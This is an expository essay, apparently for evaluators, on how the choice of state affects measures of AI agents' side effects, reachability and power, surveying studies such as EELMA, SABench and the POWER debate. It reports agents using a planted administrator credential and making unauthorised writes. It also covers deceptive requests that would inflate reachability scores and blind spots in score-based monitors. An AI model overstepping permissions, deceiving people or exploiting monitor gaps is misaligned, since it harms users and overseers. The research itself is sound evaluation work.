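The successful agent's valid username or password entries scored 0.268 bits on average, and its invalid entries scored −0.094. An action's true mutual information, averaged over everything that might follow, can't be negative, but individual terms in that average can be. Suppose half of all attempts eventually end inside the site, but only 30% do so after a wrong password. After a wrong password, an attempt that ends inside contributes log₂(0.3/0.5), or −0.74 bits, and one that ends outside contributes 0.49. Weighted 30 to 70, these average 0.12 bits. In a small sample where half the wrong-password attempts happened to end inside, they would average −0.13.

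EELMA also subtracts one learned score from another, and the errors in the two scores may not cancel. With 287 invalid entries, a training error seems a more likely explanation for the negative average than an unlucky sample. Song and colleagues describe the estimate as a lower bound that happens to fall below zero. But the difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound, so the true figure for valid entries could be above or below 0.268.

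Part of the gap between valid and invalid entries arises because usernames scored higher than passwords, whether or not they were valid, and made up 458 of the 702 valid entries but only 22 of the 287 invalid ones. The gap is 0.36 bits across all entries and 0.27 bits for passwords alone, which is still statistically significant.

The high scores for usernames suggest that EELMA wasn't measuring permission directly, since a username alone doesn't grant access. Typing the right username may score well because the agent tends to follow it with the right password. The experiment shows that a change in permission can affect the score even if no one lists permissions in advance, but only through the pages the agent later visits.

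The score also depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose it gets one attempt, and a valid password always lets it in. A valid entry then carries log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the share of attempts that are valid. That is 1 bit if half the attempts are valid, but about 0.01 if 99% are. An agent that almost always logs in correctly therefore scores almost nothing for doing so, even though it gains the same permission. A monitor that watches for high scores could miss the most competent agents.

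### An administrator account that survived a restore

Permissions can also change while the data stays the same. In the scripted tests by Kaya and colleagues, one mistake created an administrator account. On MySQL and MariaDB, the restore recovered the protected rows but did not remove the account. For those engines, the researchers had used a logical backup, a file of instructions for rebuilding the tables, together with a log of later changes. For PostgreSQL, they used a physical backup, a copy of the server's stored files that includes its roles. Restoring the PostgreSQL server to a point before the mistake removed the account.

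The MySQL server ended with the same rows as before but with an extra account, whose holder can do almost anything to the data. It was therefore in a new state if accounts count as part of the state, but not if only rows do. The study's main outcome measure included only protected rows, so it showed no loss, even though the researchers also compared the server's roles and permissions before and after each mistake.

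The difference comes from what the backups covered, so it isn't evidence that PostgreSQL is safer. The logical backups contained only the application's databases, which hold no accounts. Kaya and colleagues didn't test a physical backup or a full logical one on MySQL or MariaDB. Adding accounts to the logical backup might not be enough, because MySQL's option for this replaces only the accounts in the backup and leaves newer ones in place.

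Their study also shows that an account's permissions can understate what an agent can reach. The researchers had planted a working administrator credential in the data. In 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, agents saw the credential in 106 and used it in 24, mostly to change a table's structure. The engines correctly refused such changes from the restricted accounts, so an evaluator who inferred the available actions from those accounts' permissions would have wrongly scored the changes as unreachable.

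### Can a right ever leak?

If permissions are part of the state, computing what an agent can reach means tracing how each permission change might lead to others. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can do this for every system.

An access matrix describes permissions with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. A row resembles a set of tokens that the subject carries, and a column resembles a list stored with the object of who may use it, so the matrix covers both arrangements. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects.

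A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a matrix cell that didn't contain it before. Harrison and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a right can leak. They build a matrix that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. Each subject represents one square of the tape that serves as the machine's memory, and its rights record the symbol written there. Another right marks the machine's position and internal state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and a new subject is created whenever the machine needs more tape. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any program will finish, which is known to be impossible.

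That proof concerns a right appearing anywhere in the matrix. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, prove the same for a given subject and object, such as an agent and a price list. They also point out that the 1976 definition counts it as a leak when a subject loses a right and regains it, or when a command grants a right and removes it before finishing. The second case is a leak only if the intermediate points within a command count as states.

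Particular systems can still be easy to analyse. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read, and the only command that grants this right can be used only by someone who already has it, so nobody can ever gain it. Harrison and colleagues also give an algorithm for all systems in which each command performs a single basic operation, but such systems can't have an ordinary command that creates a file and makes its creator the owner.

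The question is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, but the computation can be enormous. With 10 accounts, 100 files and three kinds of right, there are 2^3000 possible matrices. Systems that assign permissions through roles are similarly hard to analyse. *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (2021) cites results that range from fast algorithms for restricted versions to problems that are, in the worst case, as hard as the case without creation. *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies (Extended Version)* (2010) offers a method that works backwards from the role in question, and warns that such results hold only under the assumptions that make the problem decidable.

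This means no program can compute exact undiscounted reachability for every system in which an agent can keep creating accounts or files. Discounting avoids the problem. With γ_r = 0.9, a path of 44 steps or more contributes less than 0.01, so searching shorter paths is enough to get within 0.01 of the exact value. But that search may still be too large to run, and a leak that takes a hundred steps would barely affect the score.

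If the accounts and files are fixed, an evaluator can use little computation to find rights the agent can never obtain, by ignoring every deletion. Commands in this model test only whether rights are present, so keeping old rights never blocks a command. The evaluator adds every right that some command could grant and repeats this until nothing new appears, which takes at most 3,000 rounds in the example above. Any right still missing is unreachable. A right that does appear might also be unreachable, because obtaining it may require two other rights at once, and the real system may delete one before the agent gets the other. The check also misses cases where a subject loses a right and regains it. Tripunitara and Li found that the 1976 proof for single-operation commands omitted these cases, although they count as leaks under its own definition.

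The answer also depends on which people the model includes. An owner can usually grant others access to a file, so almost any right can leak if the owner counts as a possible source. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing trusted subjects from the matrix before testing for leaks. In the version of the shop where an administrator approves upgrades, the agent can become an editor only if the evaluator keeps the administrator in the model.

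## What is the state when an agent acts through other people?

An agent can act through many people besides the administrator who approves an upgrade. When an agent sends an email, it adds a record to a mailbox and changes what the reader knows, expects and may do next. A list of states drawn up from files and databases includes the record but omits the changes in the reader.

### Deleted messages and lasting knowledge

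Suppose an agent mistakenly emails an employee's salary to a customer, who reads it. Even if the operator deletes every copy of the message, the customer still knows the figure. The situation before the mistake has a reachability of 1 if the state covers only mailboxes, but 0 if the state also covers what the customer knows.

A false message is easier to undo, because the agent can send a correction. But the reader remembers that the sender was wrong and may trust the next message less. That memory can change what happens later, unlike the timestamp on the archived report.

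Reading private data changes no record. Suppose an agent opens the salary file and the operator then withdraws its access. The files and permissions are the same as if the agent had never opened the file, yet the agent can now pass on the salary. The best policy can type the right figure without having seen it, so reachability doesn't capture this difference, for the same reason it didn't capture who held the shop's editor token. An evaluator can fix this by treating the salary as unknown. If a thousand figures are equally likely, an agent that hasn't opened the file has a 0.001 chance of sending the right one in a single attempt, while an agent that has opened it can send it with certainty.

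Another remedy is to record the reading itself. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer-service agents, defines the state as the agent's database, the user's database, and a log of every action, observation and message. Looking up a customer changes neither database but adds an entry to the log. With a complete log, however, relative reachability can no longer separate harmful actions from harmless ones, as described earlier.

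A coarser state records only who knows which secrets. With ten people and five secrets, there are fifty yes-or-no facts and so 2^50 states. If the agent can disclose any secret to anyone and nobody forgets, the first disclosure puts half the states out of reach, as breaking the first vase did.

People also act on what they think others know. If an agent emails Ann and openly copies in Bob, Ann knows that Bob has the information. If it blind-copies him, both still get the same text, but Ann doesn't know that Bob has it. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015) formalizes such cases with a rule that people who observe an action update their beliefs, while people who are unaware of it keep the beliefs they had. *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2021) describes planning in which an action can also change what people know about each other's knowledge. This knowledge about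 knowledge has no natural limit. Ann can confirm that she got the message, Bob can confirm that he saw her confirmation, and each reply adds another level.

### The person at the end of the conveyor belt

The simplest way to include a person in a model is to write their behaviour into the transition probabilities. Krakovna and colleagues do this in their conveyor belt example, where a person eats the sushi at the end of the belt. The person in the model has no actions to choose from, so they can't refuse the sushi.

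Another of their environments has a similar belt carrying a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The sushi being eaten and the vase breaking are the same kind of transition, because both happen without the agent and neither can be reversed. The difference comes from the designers, who count taking the sushi off the belt as interference but reward the agent for taking the vase off.

The baseline can instead be the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, rather than the starting state. The agent then no longer takes the sushi, because the person eats the dish in that baseline too. But with this baseline, many versions of the penalty led the agent to remove the vase, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to break, as it would have in the baseline. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

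So the baseline makes the agent leave the dish alone, and the model needs no information about what the person wants. If the person were allergic to fish, the states and transitions would be the same, and the agent would learn the same behaviour.

### Whose option is consent?

Suppose an agent can publish a report only if a manager agrees, and its first request has a 30% chance of success. The undiscounted reachability of "published" depends on how the evaluator models the manager.

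| Model of the manager | One request | Unlimited requests |
|---|---|---|
| Transition rule, with a separate 30% chance for each request | 0.3 | 1 |
| Hidden state, with a 30% chance that the manager is willing and no change of mind | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The agent's option, with the agent choosing the manager's answer | 1 | 1 |

The transition rule merges states where the manager has a reason to refuse with states where the manager has none, just as the earlier model merged deleted files with and without a backup. A manager who has a reason to refuse won't agree just because the agent keeps asking. A model that treats consent as something the agent can choose removes even the manager's ability to refuse.

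The manager can also be a second agent whose policy depends on what the first agent writes. Suppose an honest request succeeds 30% of the time, and a false claim that the lawyers have approved the report succeeds 90% of the time. Reachability uses the best policy, so it is 0.9 for a single request, and the score doesn't show that this depends on lying. An assessment of the danger an agent poses should include the lie, but a measure of what the agent can do with people's informed consent should exclude it, either by allowing only honest policies or by recording in the state what the manager was told.

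Barres and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to comparing two ways of treating a person: as separate from the agent, or as one of the agent's options. In their telecom tasks, a customer's phone has a fault, such as airplane mode being on. In the normal mode, the agent has to talk a customer, simulated by a language model, through the repair. In another mode, the agent controls the phone directly. Success was 18% lower for GPT-4.1 and 25% lower for o4-mini when the customer controlled the phone, though both models are now old.

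The simulated customer is meant to follow instructions, so a perfect agent could reach nearly the same phone settings in both modes. The drop therefore reflects what these agents achieved, and a measure based on the best possible policy would hardly show it. Some of the drop may also come from the better information given to the agent working alone, which received a summary of the problem and the criteria for success.

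### What people have seen

An agent can also limit what people manage to do by changing what they believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and a person then comes in to fetch something. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and didn't watch the robot.

The usual value function V(s) gives the total reward someone can expect from state s. That isn't well defined for this person, who chooses actions based on what they have observed, not the true state. The researchers use V(h, s) instead, where h is the person's history of observations and actions. The history determines how the person will behave, and the state determines how the kitchen will respond. The robot earns extra reward if V(h, s), averaged over what the person might want, is high when the robot finishes its work.

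The table gives the additional penalty that the person suffered under each of three robots.

| Situation | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot uses V(h, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants dishes and will check both cupboards | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person wants utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Person wants dishes and will check only one cupboard | can't finish | 0 | 0 |
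| Robot's shortest path knocks over a wet-floor sign | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard shows food that has expired | −8 | −8 | 0 |

In the third situation, the dishes are intact in the next cupboard. A list of states based on where things are would show them as easy to reach, but the person never finds them. In the last situation, a true belief leads to harm. The person sees that there is food but can't see that it has expired, and eats it.

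Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, and they acknowledge that nobody has a psychologically accurate model of belief to replace them. Their method also penalises a false belief only if it lowers the person's expected reward, so the robot receives no penalty for a lie with no practical consequences.

### Checking each write against what the user authorised

An evaluator doesn't need a model of anyone's beliefs to check whether the user authorised what the agent did. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contains a trap, such as a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. Eleven language models, which newer ones have since overtaken, attempted every task once, giving 2,211 runs.

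Each task comes with a list of goal conditions and a separate list of authorised writes. A program extracts the successful writes from the record of the agent's tool calls, replays them on the starting data to check the goal, and computes

$$\text{CD}(\tau)=\text{set}(W(\tau))\setminus(A_{\text{explicit}}\cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

Here τ is the record of the run, W(τ) is its writes, A_explicit is the list of authorised writes, and A_implicit covers minor bookkeeping writes, such as marking an email as read after answering it. The remaining writes are "collateral damage", or CD.

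In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models answered it but also commented on a linked internal ticket. A test that checks only for the reply would pass them. A state diff would catch the comment, but it can miss writes that cancel out. If an agent invites the wrong guests to a meeting and then withdraws the invitation, the calendar may end up as it began, even though the guests have already read the invitation. The researchers therefore check whether the user authorised every step that changed something, and they record which write broke which rule.

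The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs. They made an unauthorised write in 15.2% of runs, and in 7.6% such a write was visible outside the workspace. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised write.

Forty-five ambiguous tasks account for 192 of the 252 runs that met the goal and included an unauthorised write. On these tasks, the agent should ask a question, and any write counts as unauthorised. They have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) included an unauthorised write.

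The scoring ignores reads, failed calls and the severity of consequences. Ignoring reads does little harm in the test, because every model already has all the starting data in its prompt. In a real office, the scoring would miss an agent that opened private messages. A write is defined by its tool, action, target, changed fields and whether it reaches an outsider. The definition leaves out the wording of a message, so an authorised reply that revealed a colleague's salary would pass.

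The researchers rescored the runs under three more permissive rules. The last column gives the rank correlation between each rule's ordering of the models and the default ordering.

| Rule | Runs with an unauthorised write | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 15.2% | not applicable |
| Forgive more bookkeeping | 15.2% | 1.00 |
| Forgive extra actions on any item the user authorised | 13.3% | 0.96 |
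| Count only writes visible outside the workspace | 7.6% | 0.83 |

If only externally visible writes count, the broad ordering of the models stays the same, but some pairs swap places. GLM-5 made unauthorised writes of any kind in fewer runs than GPT-5.4-mini (11.9% against 17.4%), but made externally visible ones in more runs (8.0% against 6.0%). Counting only external writes also treats a comment on an internal ticket as harmless, though colleagues will read it and may act on it.

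People don't fully agree on the authorisation lists either. Three annotators judged 106 possible writes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. The other 28 had no clear majority, so it is uncertain what the user had consented to for about a quarter of these writes.

Telling agents to stop and ask before risky writes reduced unauthorised writes by 52% to 71% in three models on 115 tasks, but lowered the goal rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. That drop would probably be smaller in practice, because nobody in SABench answers the agent's question. A user who replied "yes, go ahead" would let many of the stopped runs finish.

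### Measuring the power of the people involved

Other researchers measure how much power people have when an agent acts among them. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, had already defined negative side effects by what they do to the agency of others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* turns the idea into a score for a bystander, someone who shares a space with an assistant and its user. The loss is

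$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

where J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over a run with discounting, π_A is the trained assistant's policy, and π_ref is the policy of a reference assistant that acts at random.

Measuring how much a bystander's own actions affect the next state can reveal a loss that reachability misses. If an assistant decides which room the bystander enters next, every room may remain within reach, but the bystander's actions no longer affect which one they enter.

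The experiments used simulated people on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The state contains everyone's position, the goals of the user and the bystander, and the layout, but not the two people's beliefs or consent. Both people plan paths to their goals by a fixed rule, so they can't object or change their behaviour after the assistant has blocked them several times.

The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its abilities and its objective. Both extremes come from an assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The figure was 27% when this assistant was trained to maximise the user's empowerment and 96% when it was trained to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers suggest that the second assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to eliminate that noise.

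These percentages count any loss, however small, and they depend on using a random assistant as the reference. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there. A random assistant sometimes moves it, so leaving it counts as disempowerment. If the reference were an assistant that does nothing, the same behaviour would not count as a loss.

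Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, calculate empowerment for several agents at once by treating everyone else's actions as interference on each agent's channel. With one action and one sensor reading, the capacity is

$$\mathfrak{E}=\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N+I}\right)$$

where S is the strength of the agent's own effect on the reading, N is sensor noise and I is the interference from others. With S = 15 and N = 1, the agent has 2 bits if it is alone and 1 bit if the others add interference of 4. Each agent's best way of acting depends on how the others act, so the method adjusts them in turn until none can gain by changing alone.

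In one test, an elastic cord linked two pendulums, and each agent could turn only its own. When both maximised their own empowerment, a much stronger agent tended to hold itself upright and restrain the weaker one. If one agent maximised the other's empowerment, the other could get upright even when it would otherwise have been too weak. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, ordinary alignment with neighbours lowered average empowerment as everyone turned the same way. Agents that maximised their own empowerment split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

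In Shah and colleagues' model, the state consists of physical quantities such as angles and headings, and each agent's sensor picks out that agent's own angle. They note that the choice of sensor affects the behaviour that emerges. The method doesn't suit an agent that works by email, because an email has its effect through the reader's decisions, and the model treats other agents' decisions as noise. They leave influence over others to future work.

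*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* includes more about people. It takes as given a model of how each person would behave in every state for every goal they might have, and this model can include their mistakes, their expectations of others and the social norms they follow. From it come C_g, the discounted chance that the person attains goal g, and a power score of

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

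Squaring C_g gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Two goals they can attain with certainty give 1 bit, whereas four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits. C_g is based on the person's expected behaviour, not their best possible behaviour, so an option they would never find or would usually get wrong adds little.

Asking for consent can therefore raise a person's score. Suppose someone gives the wrong order 10% of the time, each round of asking takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the agent obeys at once, the discounted chance of getting the intended result is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation first raises it to 0.96, but a second confirmation lowers it slightly. Ordinary empowerment is calculated as if people choose perfectly, so it gives the agent no reason to ask.

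People's beliefs affect this score only through their actions, so an agent can raise the score by deceiving them. Suppose two neighbours would each help clear a shared drain only if they expected the other to help. If an agent falsely tells each that the other has promised to come, it may get the drain cleared and leave both able to attain more goals. To counter this incentive, both this paper and its forerunner, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), suggest penalising the gap between what people believe others will do and what the model predicts they will do. An evaluator has to write down people's beliefs, at least those about each other's behaviour, to calculate that penalty.

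## Does the agent's own interface settle what the states are?

The evaluator has made every choice so far, from matching web pages to writing down people's beliefs. One proposal instead defines which situations are distinct by the agent's own interface, meaning its actions and observations. Turner, lead author of the POWER paper, defended this position in an online dispute over whether POWER depends on arbitrary modelling decisions.

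### An unread blog and a red ghost

A commenter who writes as ofer raised the objection with the example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's content, two different courses of action can never lead to the same state, because the blog records the difference. The graph of states becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. With an independent random reward for each state, all states then have equal POWER, since each is the root of an identical tree. The student could lose all their money without losing any POWER, as long as they could keep blogging.

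Turner restated the objection with an example that splits only one state. An agent can go down to a single final state, or right to a region with three final states. When γ is close to 1, going right is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. But if the state at the bottom is really a million states that look alike to us, going down is optimal for nearly all reward functions.

Turner wrote that he had once accepted this objection but now thought it was wrong. His example is the video game Pac-Man, in which touching a ghost kills the player. Most reward functions favour avoiding the red ghost, because death leaves the agent stuck in a "game over" state. The objection is that someone could reverse this result by declaring that the "game over" state is really five googolplex states. Turner replies that a program playing Pac-Man has a definite input, such as an image of the screen, and a definite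 output, such as a number for each direction. If its next input depends only on its current input and action, these encodings and the rules of the game determine the whole MDP. Whether "game over" is five googolplex states is then a testable claim about the encoding, and the claim is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to head for the ghost.

The agent's interface determines the number of game-over states, but there can be more than one. In Turner's version, the game-over screen shows the final configuration of the maze, so dying early and dying late can produce different screens, which are different states. Two people who disagreed about the number could settle it by examining the program.

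### Who chose the interface?

Adam Shimi, another participant, replied that the choice of states had only moved to the interface. A designer could give the Pac-Man agent three states: the start, the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Each direction then leads to one final state, and avoiding the ghost no longer counts as seeking power. Shimi didn't think every encoding was acceptable, though. An agent with one this crude would play poorly, and one with googolplexes of states would be useless as a model. Sensible encodings lie between these extremes, and Shimi expected most of them to lead to the same conclusions about power.

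Turner answered that the agent's architecture is an empirical question. The two agree on the central point that a given architecture fixes the states and actions, and that what happens when the agent acts is then a fact about the world. Turner doesn't claim that one architecture is right for every agent. To predict how future agents will behave, he would list the encodings that developers might give them, choose a distribution of reward functions for each, and apply the theorems case by case. He finds it plausible, but doesn't assert, that the choice of encoding seldom matters much in practice.

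In the archived report example, the choice between two reasonable file viewers for the agent determines whether the archive or the folder has more POWER. The archive has nine states and more POWER than the folder if the viewer displays the label, but one state and less POWER if the viewer hides it.

Shimi also worried that testing a claim about states might require running optimal agents, which is unwise if they might be dangerous. Turner replied that knowing the encodings and the dynamics is enough. This helps evaluators, who can read an agent's code before anyone runs it.

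Turner and ofer both accepted that POWER is equal everywhere if the state includes a log of every action and rewards are independent across states. But ofer took this as a sign that something had gone wrong, because a log that affects nothing shouldn't change whether agents tend to seek power. Turner held that the log does change whether they do for most goals defined over the enlarged states, because such goals can reward any sequence of actions. He would recover the original result by carrying over the original goals, which ignore the log.

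They also disagreed about how unusual such a log is. According to ofer, a security camera would do the same job if its video were part of the state. Turner replied that a camera stops recording an agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, whereas the log continues. But ofer also argued that in a deterministic world whose dynamics can run backwards, a complete physical description already reveals what the agent did, except where two actions have exactly the same effect. A sufficiently detailed state description would then contain the log's information even if no one had built a log.

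### Counting only what the agent can sense

The original definition of empowerment follows a similar rule, counting outcomes at the agent's sensors. Salge and colleagues describe an experiment by Klyubin and colleagues that shows how much the measure depends on those sensors. An agent on a grid with a box in the middle can step in any of four directions or stay put. On an open grid, a sequence of five actions can take it to any of 61 squares, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. The researchers varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense the box.

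When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was the same on every square, as if there were no box. When it could also sense the box, empowerment was higher near it, because two routes to the same square could leave the box in different places. When the agent couldn't push the box, empowerment was lower nearby whether or not the agent could sense it, because the box blocked its way.

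An agent that can push the box has the same effect on the world whether or not it senses the box, yet adding or removing the sensor changes which squares score highest for empowerment. That dependence on sensing makes sense for a measure meant to guide an organism, which can't aim for effects it never notices, but it is a defect in a measure of influence. For example, an agent that sends emails and never sees a reply or a delivery notice would have no empowerment over the people who read them.

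Adding sensors can also make the measure useless. If the agent senses every action it has ever taken, its empowerment depends only on the number of command sequences it can issue, as it did with the complete log. On the same grid, five-step empowerment is then about 11.6 bits on every square, just as every state had equal POWER in the blog. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents that know everything and can do everything have no reason to prefer one state to another. They conclude that useful scores require limits on both sensing and acting, and that how to find the right limits is an open question.

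*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes an experiment that deliberately limited which outcomes counted as different. An agent in a block world inspired by Minecraft could move, pick up blocks, place them and destroy them. It chose each action by estimating how many outcomes it could reach in the following 15 steps. The researchers distinguished outcomes only by the agent's position, so a hole or a tower counted only if it changed where the agent could go. The agents improved their mobility. Those that could climb one block at a time dug down and built staircases from what they had dug up, and when a stream of lava divided the world, they bridged it. The researchers suggest that sensors for nearby blocks could have given the agents a reason to build other kinds of structures.

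These agents had complete information about the blocks and used it to predict the effects of their actions, but the researchers left the blocks out when they counted outcomes. So even with a fully specified interface, someone had to decide which of the things the agent could observe would count.

### When the state is a growing text

Turner's reply requires that the agent's next observation depend only on its current observation and action. Language-model agents rarely meet this condition. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the usual formal model, in which the agent receives only a partial observation of the environment's state at each turn and chooses its action from the whole history of observations and actions. For example, when a page reads "Saved", what the agent will see when it reopens the document depends on what it saved,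 which the page doesn't show. The latest observation alone therefore can't serve as the state.

Jiang (2019) notes in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that any partially observable system can be treated as an MDP whose states are histories. Many agents already work this way. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) describe the convention in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*. The surrounding software adds each observation and action to a text, and the model receives the whole text at every step.

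Under Turner's rule, the states are these texts. Every step makes the text longer, so no state ever recurs, and ofer's blog is now part of the interface. If the agent can send the same k messages at every step and the replies involve no chance, each text has k possible successors, whatever condition the server is in, and all states have equal POWER for as long as the run continues. Deleting a customer database lowers the agent's POWER no more than correcting a spelling mistake does. If some replies are random, POWER can vary, but only with how predictable the replies are. Ending the run does lower POWER, because the text stops growing, much as the security camera stops recording the choices of a destroyed agent, but very little else would affect the score.

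This conclusion about agents that use tools is inferred from the dispute; neither side stated it. They did discuss a simpler case, a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far. Turner agreed that its POWER would be constant if it could keep writing after the customer had closed the window. He saw no problem with that, because nothing in such a model limits what the chatbot can write. Constant POWER is harder to accept for an agent with access to a server, because the evaluator wants to know what happens to the server.

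Developers can avoid the endless text by giving the model a summary. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) uses the task description, the last k pairs of observations and actions, and the current observation, and calls this text s, the usual symbol for a state. States can now recur, but how many there are depends on the choice of k. Suppose an agent has nine commands and the evaluator counts the possible contexts as outcomes. A window of ten steps can hold 9^10 different command sequences, which gives at least 31.7 bits. A window of twenty steps doubles that minimum to 63.4 bits, even though the server is the same.

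A window can also violate the condition that Turner's reply depends on. If an agent became an editor thirty steps ago, its window may not show this, yet its role determines whether its next command will work. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes such agents, which have a bounded window of history and only partial observations.

The agent's own needs could determine the summary instead. Chittepu and colleagues observe that in most memory systems the designer still largely specifies what the memory holds, and they search for a better summary automatically. A language model proposes short programs that update a record after every step. They look for programs that shorten the model's input while keeping at least 90% of the success it had with the full history. Across ten families of tasks in two text-based simulations, one of household chores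 and one of science experiments, they detected no systematic difference in success between using these records and using the full history.

How much the summaries shortened the input varied greatly between tasks. For finding an object and putting it somewhere, the program cut the input by 71%. It records the agent's location, the containers it has searched, the target's location, what the agent is holding, and the current phase of the task. For a similar task with two objects, the reduction was only 7%. For experiments on forces, the record was slightly longer than the full history, although the search aimed to shorten it.

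This is a more principled way to choose a summary than picking a round number for k, but the result applies only to one model, one family of tasks and one tolerance for failure. The method is also unsuited to measuring side effects, because it discards the information that such a measure needs. In the object-moving task, none of the entries would show that the agent had broken a vase on the way, since remembering the vase doesn't help it put the object in place.

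### Where does the agent end?

Turner's rule also assumes that we know which part of the system is the agent. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a system for training agents, treats a snapshot of the running agent as the state and distinguishes it from the input, which is the part of the snapshot given to the language model. The same installation has at least two interfaces, depending on what counts as the agent. If the model alone is the agent, its observations are the prompts it receives. If the agent is the model plus the program around it, its observations are what websites and tools send back, and the prompts are internal.

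Jiang shows that moving the boundary between agent and environment can change which policy is optimal. The simplest case is a video game in which a program shrinks each image before passing it to a neural network. The shrinking can be treated as part of the environment or part of the agent. Many learning algorithms behave identically either way, but the optimal policy and the best achievable return can differ.

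The following example is adapted from one of Jiang's, with numbers added. An agent takes one of two routes, each ending in room A or room B, and then presses one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 in room A, the right button gives 1 in room B, and the wrong button gives 0. The first route leads to room A 90% of the time and the second 50%. An agent that can see which room it is in gets 1 by either route. An agent that can't see the room does best by taking the first route and pressing left, which gives 0.9 on average. If someone closes the first route, attainable utility falls by 0.4 for the agent that can't see the room and stays the same for the one that can. Suppose a tool reports the room to the surrounding program, which leaves it out of the prompt. Closing the first route then lowers attainable utility by 0.4 if the agent is the model alone, but has no effect on it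 if the agent includes the program.

All the measures except effective empowerment assume the best policy, and can therefore change with the boundary. Jiang identifies the average return of a fixed policy from the usual starting conditions as one quantity that does not. Anyone can estimate it by running the agent many times, without specifying where the agent ends. The value of a fixed policy from each individual state does depend on the boundary, because the boundary determines what the states are.

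Effective empowerment also describes a fixed policy, but its score too depends on what the state includes, because its formula uses the state at each step. If the state includes the random numbers that the model will use to choose its words, the state already determines the agent's next action. The action then adds no information, so the score is zero.

This affects evaluators who test reachability by resetting a system and trying again. They can restore a copy of the computer's memory or start afresh and replay the same commands. Jiang notes that both are valid resets, but for different boundaries. The copied memory includes the random-number generator, so a simulated manager who agrees to 30% of requests would give the same answer to the same request after every restore. Publishing the report would then look either certain or impossible. If evaluators instead replayed the commands with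 new random numbers each time, the manager would agree about 30% of the time.

The boundary may move during a run. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent's control and understanding grow. A coding agent that writes a script for searching server logs finishes the run with a command and a kind of observation it didn't have at the start.

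### Two interfaces on one scale

Salge and colleagues hold that empowerment values stay comparable even if an agent's body changes completely. The unit is always the bit, but in the box experiment a new sensor gave the agent more bits without giving it any more influence. Klyubin and colleagues also evolved sensor layouts to maximise an agent's empowerment, with a small penalty for each sensor to avoid degenerate results. No such penalty applies when a software company adds detail to the messages its agent receives.

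Suppose two agents work for the same shop. The first can set any of four prices and sees only prices. The second can attach any of nine notes to an order and sees only notes. The table gives their one-step empowerment, in bits, under five ways of counting outcomes.

| What counts as an outcome | Price agent | Note agent |
|---|---|---|
| What each agent itself sees | 2 | 3.17 |
| Prices only | 2 | 0 |
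| Notes only | 0 | 3.17 |
| Anything that either agent sees | 2 | 3.17 |
| Only what both agents see | 0 | 0 |

If each agent's own interface defines its states, the note agent scores higher. Counting everything either agent sees would include whatever detail each developer chose to display, so it is less fair than it looks. Nothing is left to compare if only what both see counts. Most shop owners would probably want the list of prices, or a list that gives some notes more weight than others, and neither interface supplies that.

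One comparison that does work comes from the block world in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, which tested three bodies: one that could climb a block, one that couldn't climb, and one that could fly. Each agent reshaped its own copy of a small world, and the researchers then estimated how much empowerment the other two would have had in its place. The climber generally did best in the world it had built, and the flyer did best in the world it had cleared. The agent that couldn't climb had less empowerment than the others in most worlds, including the one it had arranged.

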